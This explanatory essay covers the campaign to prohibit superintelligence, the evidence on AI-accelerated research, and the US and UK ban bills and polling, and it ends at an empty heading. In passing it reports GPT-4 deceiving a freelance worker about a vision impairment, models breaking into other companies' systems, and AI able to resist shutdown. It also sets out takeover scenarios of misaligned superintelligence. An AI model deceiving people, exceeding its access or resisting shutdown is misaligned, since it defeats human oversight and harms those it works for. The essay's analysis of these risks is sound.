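# Safety advocates who believe AI companies mean to build superintelligence, and want it prohibited

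## What the companies say they are building, and why some advocates believe them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the current term common. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, usually meaning a system about as capable as a skilled person across most kinds of work. Since 2024, several large AI companies have named superintelligence as their aim. Many observers treat this as publicity, but a group of safety advocates believes the companies and wants governments to prohibit the work.

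The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014, has organised much of this campaign. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major lab paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. In October 2025 FLI went further and published its Statement on Superintelligence, which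 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

### The stated goals

OpenAI's founders wrote in the company's 2018 charter that they were working towards AGI. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June he described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In the autumn he gave dates for automating AI research as a step towards that goal, with an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

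Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024. He and his two co-founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Investors valued the company at $32 billion within a year, although it had nothing on sale.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and hired Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang's data company, Scale AI, had just sold Meta a 49% stake for $14.3 billion. In an open letter that July, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. In an August 2026 essay, he wrote that the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

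Microsoft followed in November 2025 with a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who said he wanted a "humanist" superintelligence that would stay within limits and serve people, for instance in medical diagnosis. That is a smaller ambition than the word suggests, because a program that diagnosed disease better than every doctor would still fall short of outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Zuckerberg has stated no threshold for what would count as "personal superintelligence." OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence Inc. come closest to promising what the advocates fear.

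Wang made the bluntest statement so far in an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", which he posted on X on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude model. Wang argued that the hardest part of building systems smarter than humans is probably over (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*). He wrote that the models will be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

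In *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Wang answered his critics by saying that this path was avoidable. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months and to Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on customers. So Wang, who heads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, thinks that superintelligence is coming, that people may lose control of it, and that Meta can go on building if it shows restraint. Advocates of a ban accept the first two claims and reject the third.

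### The argument for stopping them

FLI, the campaign group ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, each put the case in their own words. Its skeleton is common to all of them:

1. Several companies say that they intend to build superintelligence.
2. They have the money, staff and results to make success a realistic prospect.
3. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
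4. So the law should stop the companies before they build one.

The documents establish premise 1 if it means only that companies state the goal. The companies may or may not mean it, and their sincerity matters because people who are earnestly trying are more likely to succeed. The argument depends mostly on premise 3.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, state the strongest form of that premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers make a modern AI model with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they cannot read the finished system's aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training therefore selects for good behaviour during training, and that a system can behave well then while having aims that later diverge from its makers' aims. Their main analogy is evolution, which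 selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly foreign aims would have no reason to keep humans alive and, being more capable, would win any conflict. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they could not do so here because the first real failure would kill everyone. The book applies this conclusion to any superintelligence that anyone makes with "anything remotely like current techniques".

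In a review that September, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution is a poor guide because developers can choose what a model trains on, test it in many settings and correct one generation before building the next. In his view, the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in ability that would make the earlier tests worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares think some gap between the tests and the real situation is unavoidable, because testing a system too weak to overpower its makers cannot show what it would do once it was strong enough. The main dispute is over how well evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones, and nobody can settle it by experiment in advance.

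The case for prohibition can also rest on weaker claims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that the danger comes mainly from agency, meaning a system's pursuit of goals through its own actions. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. On this view, the control problem is unsolved but perhaps solvable, and a ban would give researchers more time to work on it. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, argues that the methods for aligning AI systems with the people they serve are imperfect, and that developers are unlikely to fix the faults before the systems become very powerful. When OpenAI announced a research team on the problem in July 2023, it conceded that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent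 AI". It disbanded the team less than a year later.

### The marketing reading

One interpretation is that companies talk about superintelligence mainly as marketing, to attract staff, investors and attention. The venture firm Foundation Capital argues in *Narrative power in the AI era* that once models had reached roughly human performance on the usual tests, the companies needed a new target, which superintelligence provided. The firm adds that the word justified Meta's enormous capital spending and helped it hire, since a superintelligence lab appeals more to top researchers than "an ad-optimization effort".

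Other critics make the same charge about the warnings. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that AI start-ups want the public to be afraid, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of plenty as parts of the same sales effort, both of which draw attention from harms that AI does now. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, alleged a political motive in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is a company's bending of its industry's rules in its own favour. He made the same charge in November 2026 against proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slowing AI development.

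The companies' record of predictions gives this reading some support, because a target that moves whenever it comes close looks like a slogan. Lockwood, who collects such statements on a personal site, notes that Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away in September 2024 and in 2025 called AGI "not a super-useful term". Lockwood takes this as a general retreat from the rhetoric of superintelligence, but the letters and blog posts of 2025 suggest otherwise, since Altman and Zuckerberg took up the word "superintelligence" that year.

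Sceptics also point to how people at the labs behave, asking why Sutskever would have left OpenAI to start a smaller lab if superintelligence were near. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects such arguments and counters that the labs' behaviour is compatible with imminent superintelligence. People leave companies over pride, money and disagreements about safety, whatever they expect of the technology. Zuckerberg raised a better version of the puzzle in his August essay, writing that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to end most human relevance "would rush to build that future". The usual answer is that a rival would otherwise build it first.

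Decent evidence suggests that many of these people are sincere. In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, a line that the technology newsletter Platformer quoted in its review of Zuckerberg's essay. Altman wrote this months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Neither case shows that the beliefs are true, and a founder can believe something and also profit from repeating it.

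Even if the critics are right about every motive, their argument lowers confidence only in premises 1 and 2, because a company that uses superintelligence as a slogan may not be trying very hard to build it and may be exaggerating its results. The argument does not weaken the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, since a company's reasons for mentioning a danger don't affect whether engineers can contain it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies shut out of this work, also have no AI product to sell. Sacks's charge fits a licensing scheme that only rich incumbents can afford, but it fits a prohibition badly because a prohibition would end the incumbents' own leading project.

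Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, this reading has a limit, because chips work equally well whether a company buys them to impress investors or out of conviction. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and Lichtenberg notes that it has raised the lower end of its guidance at every quarterly report since January.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Results are a better test of premise 2 than motives, which are hard to observe. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the work at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, compared with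 about 21% each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies' claims are only marketing. But the agents are still a long way from superintelligence. The best one fell short of the professional on most projects, and even a score of 100% would mean only matching competent freelancers on computer work, whereas superintelligence means beating everyone at nearly everything. AI's abilities are also strikingly uneven. In the same month that Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of these jobs, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, that he had produced with Claude.

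Recursive self-improvement would be the quickest route to superintelligence, but the evidence on it conflicts. Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. They had access to internal benchmark scores and computing data, and could interview about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

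Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's own contribution accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Some of this evidence is weak. The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which may mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR's staff wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. People who think the companies' claims are marketing may also point to the timing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*,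 note that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR accepts no payment for such work, and many who follow the subject had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

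Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in under a year. That requires the curve to hold and no bottleneck to appear, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says in *When AI builds itself* that "We are not there yet".

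Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. It said this in October 2026, around the release of the model covered in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the technology news site Decrypt, reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the lab credited the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet only a month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

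The two statements may be compatible. The article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than Anthropic's definition. If the statements conflict, the October findings deserve more trust because they include measurements, whereas someone giving an interview may be promoting a product. The evidence suggests that AI now speeds up AI research considerably in at least one leading company, that the effect may not be general, and that no lab has fully automated the research.

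The risk of catastrophe from a superintelligence program is the chance that the program succeeds multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does, so doubting the companies lowers the risk only in proportion. To use purely illustrative figures, someone who believes the companies might give them a 50% chance of success and put the chance of catastrophe after success at 10%, for an overall risk of 5%. Someone who thinks the companies' claims are marketing might lower the chance of success to 10% and keep the other figure, which still leaves a 1% risk. To reduce the risk to 0.01% by doubting the companies alone, the sceptic would have to put their chance of success at 0.1%, which is difficult to defend given the results of 2026.

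Disagreement about whether superintelligence can be controlled affects the estimated risk at least as much as disagreement about whether companies can build it. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of catastrophe after success near 100%, so even at the sceptic's 10% chance of success, the risk would be about 10%, double the believer's total. If MacAskill's objection holds, the risk is lower. The two chances also depend on each other, because the sooner a company succeeds, the less time anyone has to solve the control problem.

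If the companies are never going to build superintelligence, a law against it gives up few of the benefits they promise. The sceptic's remaining objection is that such a law might also restrict ordinary AI. That risk depends on how the drafters define what they forbid.

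## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the bills that followed

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble to this one-sentence demand defines superintelligence strictly, as AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, and lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

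The sentence doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. AI has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The closest is the International AI Safety Report, but its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the Statement, so the companies would be unlikely to accept his panel as neutral. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a prediction about particular companies under commercial pressure. Agreeing that somebody could build it safely would not be enough.

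Public buy-in has similar gaps. The Statement sets no threshold for support, gives no way to measure it, and doesn't specify whose public counts, although a superintelligence built in California would also affect people in Lagos. A company could also try to manufacture the support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembered hearing people there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 2025).

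The hardest gap to fill is which systems the prohibition covers. The definition describes a finished system, but the prohibition applies to development, and developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. A regulator would therefore have to stop the work at some earlier point, which the Statement does not specify.

### Who signed, and what they meant

More than 700 people had signed the Statement by the end of the first day. Mowshowitz, a signatory himself, counted 32,214 within days. In November 2025 the AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000, and by July 2026 the Statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is over twice the number who signed FLI's 2023 letter asking for a pause.

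The list of signatories is more unusual for its breadth than its length. FLI's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI researchers Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It counts five Nobel laureates, including Beatrice Fihn, who led the anti-nuclear campaign that won the 2017 Peace Prize. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Pope Francis's AI adviser Paolo Benanti; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed.

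The initial signatories did not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the one-sentence 2023 warning about extinction, or Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter.

The signatories' comments show that they disagreed about what they were asking for. Bengio wrote about what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treats it as a possible destination. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said "experts want to ban it".

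Others rejected the goal itself. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need to reach for it, and Moore called creating it immoral as well as dangerous. Their objections would remain even if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, whereas Bengio and Russell would then have reason to lift the prohibition.

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising, and said that this was what big technology companies meant by "superintelligence". That may be a fair description of Meta's "personal superintelligence", but none of those products comes close to meeting the Statement's definition, and a ban on superintelligence would still allow companies to sell them.

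According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement but signed to avoid a quarrel over small differences. The list of signatories is good evidence that people who disagree about nearly everything oppose building superintelligence now, but much weaker evidence that they would support the same law.

### The dispute over vagueness

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until that August, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He thought somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the whole world coordinated to prevent it. In Mowshowitz's account, that coordination would create a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which Ball considered worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed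 the argument and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared value first and work out the law afterwards, as the opponents of slavery did. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark drew a comparison with child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour restrictions are far easier to put into practice.

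Tegmark is right that a demand can come before its definitions. Ball nearly conceded this when he said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed superintelligence for ever. But the comparison with child labour fails on enforcement, as Ball said. A country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing. If the advocates are right about the danger, a country gains much less from banning superintelligence on its own, because a system built abroad could still kill its citizens.

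Ball's fear of unchecked power is less convincing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors into chemical plants around the world, but it has no army and leaves governments to punish offenders. A similar agency for AI might be too weak to stop a determined programme, but its power would not be unchecked. Ball would need to show that nothing between unrestricted development and a world authority could work, and he makes no such argument in the exchange as Mowshowitz reports it.

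Ball's best objection was that he could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasted until somebody had proved superintelligence safe. The objection surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions for lifting the ban as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz thinks that nobody can prove superintelligence safe and that the realistic standard is an acceptable level of risk, but the Statement does not specify one.

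Drug companies avoid this difficulty by giving a new compound to a few volunteers before selling it to millions. William MacAskill disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares about whether superintelligence has any equivalent to such a trial. Scientists could reach a consensus without breaking the ban if today's models are good evidence about much stronger ones. Otherwise, no research that obeys the ban could satisfy its first condition, and a temporary prohibition would in practice be permanent.

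Mowshowitz also wrote that the Statement's loudest critics think superintelligence is a long way off, so on their own view any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years. Within eleven months, legislators had proposed bills that tested this prediction.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). The ban would be permanent, without either of the Statement's conditions, and only a later Congress could lift it.

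The bill forbids anyone to build or deploy AI that outperforms people in most cognitive fields or tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

It also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

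A separate pause would begin immediately for systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before releasing a system to the public. The threshold is low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much computing to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

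Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says companies would face "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason that November, objected that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors had said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one forbidden trait. Schlangen added that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

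Schlangen is right about the traits. Whether current models "greatly accelerate" research is debatable, since the evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind conflicts. But an AI system would be legal only if it had none of the six traits, and the others are easier to find. By the time the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems. GPT-4 had also deceived a human in a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023. It persuaded a freelance worker to solve an anti-robot puzzle for it by writing that it had a vision impairment.

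Schlangen presents this as a defect, but the sponsors may not see it as one, because they cited the same break-ins as a reason for the bill. Their plan also has the new department supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model after removing the forbidden trait. But under the wording Reason quotes, the company would be breaking the law by possessing the model until the trait was removed.

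The objection weakens Mowshowitz's reassurance more. He expected a sensible ban to leave ordinary development almost untouched for years, but the first American draft bill would immediately halt work on every leading model. Krishnan's "Stop AI" label was unfair to the Statement but fits this bill much better, although Casar insists that the pause would not cover all AI.

Even some allies did not endorse the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that "a more measured approach is necessary", Roll Call reported. Steinhauser had called earlier that month for an enforceable deal with China, so he evidently believes the danger is real rather than marketing.

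Some employees of the companies the bill would restrain support it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thought the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The report describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time that Congress ends in January 2027.

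### The British bill

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which aims at "effective prevention" of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, give the government powers to monitor and restrict its precursors, and create offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also require ministers to seek a global ban.

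The bill defines superintelligence mainly by the threat it poses, not by its intelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Sobel explained the thinking in Parliament by comparing a superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI and Sobel had already taken this approach in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence partly by its ability to "escape human oversight".

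On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel has written that over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's broader call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The letter may have fewer names only because its organisers had little time, but Ball would have predicted the difference, because a general demand is easier to support than a criminal statute.

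The government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The Commons set the second reading for Friday 13 November. The bill may still make no progress that day, because backbench bills share a few Fridays a year and one MP's objection can block any bill that the House has not had time to debate. Such bills very rarely become law without government support.

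A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence within its borders and then gather other states into a coalition. A British law would matter more than the country's size suggests because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though the company could train its models abroad. The plan also bears on Ball's dilemma, since neither the British nor the American bill creates a world authority. Each restricts domestic work and directs the government to negotiate with other states, which makes it weaker than the body Ball feared but also unable to stop a foreign laboratory.

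### Which systems the definitions cover

The definitions differ enough to change which systems would be illegal today. FLI's own launch announcement lowers the threshold from "essentially all" cognitive tasks to "most" and drops "significantly". On 3 September, the American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, proposed in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to ban any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the bill they introduced twenty days later, a system has to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks to be banned.

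| Text | What the system must do | The best systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not covered |
| FLI announcement | Outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Probably not covered |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks | Probably covered |
| US bill, main definition | Beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity | Depends on which humans |
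| US bill, precursor traits | Show any one of six traits | Covered |
| UK bill | Be able to damage national security seriously by overcoming human authorities | Probably not covered |

The earlier American wording would have caused problems immediately. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, Astra already matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would make it a superintelligence under the sponsors' summary, though it fell far short of the Statement's definition.

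The later wording does not specify whose performance a system has to beat. Claude Fable 5.2 equalled or beat a professional on less than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it falls short of "most" if the comparison is with experts. It might well meet the definition if the comparison is with an average adult, who could not produce an architectural drawing or an animation. A court would have to choose between those readings, and prison terms would depend on its choice.

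Definitions based on danger avoid the question of whom to measure against, but nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity. A regulator would have to rely on proxies such as computing power or particular abilities. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons shows how proxies can fail. It identified many rifles by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and kept selling nearly identical guns. A limit of 10²⁵ operations has a similar weakness. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the limit.

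In November 2026 Casar proposed what he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican votes. Reason points out that his existing bill mentions the term once and never defines it. Anthropic's definition, which requires full autonomy, would not cover today's models or a laboratory where AI did nearly all the research and a few people approved the results. Advocates who want to stop the process before it becomes fully autonomous would need a broader definition that specifies how much AI help is too much.

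## What polls show about public consent

Advocates of a prohibition argue that the companies are risking everyone's lives without the public's consent. The Statement therefore makes strong public buy-in its second condition. FLI cites a poll as evidence that this buy-in is missing today. It paid for the poll and published it on 19 October 2025, three days before the Statement.

### FLI's poll

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and an online panel. It weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points.

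Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description of "superhuman AI" that respondents read before answering. The term meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build such systems. Many AI researchers, the description added, thought the step up from "expert-level AI", which performs about as well as skilled human experts, could take only months or even weeks. It ended with proponents' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

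Sixty-four percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% gave answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and 16% were in favour. For expert-level AI, 57% were opposed, 22% gave ambiguous answers and 17% were in favour. The largest difference between the two technologies was in the share of people who would never allow development, which was only 17% for expert-level AI.

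Respondents also rated several approaches to developing "advanced AI", one at a time. An immediate pause until developers prove safety drew 64% support, and slow, heavily regulated development drew 73%. Neither number measures support for prohibiting superintelligence, because both approaches allow development under some conditions.

The main result sounded closer to the Statement in FLI's press release than it did in the poll answers. Hardin said in the release that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". But nearly half of that 64% had rejected superintelligence on any terms, and the rest chose an option that, as Bryson Gillette describes it, required confirmation but didn't mention scientists.

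In the same press release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 5% wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark's figure counts everyone else. That includes the 16% with ambiguous views, about 4% who fitted none of the three groups, and roughly 11% who were content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes. Those processes include trying to beat competitors to a new product, so this last group can hardly be counted as opposing a race. The poll does support the weaker claim that opponents of building superhuman AI now outnumber supporters by four to one.

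### How far to trust the result

FLI had an obvious interest in the result, and the description that respondents read could have pushed them towards the answer FLI wanted. The line about months or weeks was based on a view that some researchers hold, but the description included no opposing view. Few respondents seem to have been persuaded, though, because Bryson Gillette found that few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI.

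Respondents also saw benefits in superhuman AI, presumably including most of those who opposed it. When asked to rate reasons for and against developing it, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to do so, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death, while 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to.

The separate ratings of approaches are less reliable, because one person could support conflicting approaches. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, the group's most popular approach, so at least some of them must have supported both. The 64% against superhuman AI came from a question that avoided this problem by sorting each person into a single position.

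FLI also emphasizes that people who know more about AI are more likely to oppose superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do, and opposition rose from 49% among low scorers to 64% in the middle group and 72% among high scorers. But the questions included whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The correct answer to both is yes, and people who follow the warnings of groups such as FLI are more likely to know that. The score may therefore partly measure agreement with FLI, the poll's sponsor.

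Age probably contributes too, since 47% of high scorers were 55 or older and opponents were older than average. Some low scorers may have had no firm opinions, or clicked through without reading. Low scorers as a group were less impressed than high scorers by nearly everything, including abundance (54% versus 71%) and extinction (48% versus 79%).

The pattern reversed when people rated their own knowledge. Some 36% of those in favour of developing superhuman AI claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55% of opponents claimed basic knowledge or none. A quiz usually measures knowledge better than self-assessment does, but the poll gives little reason to think that learning more about AI would turn people against superintelligence.

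### What other pollsters found

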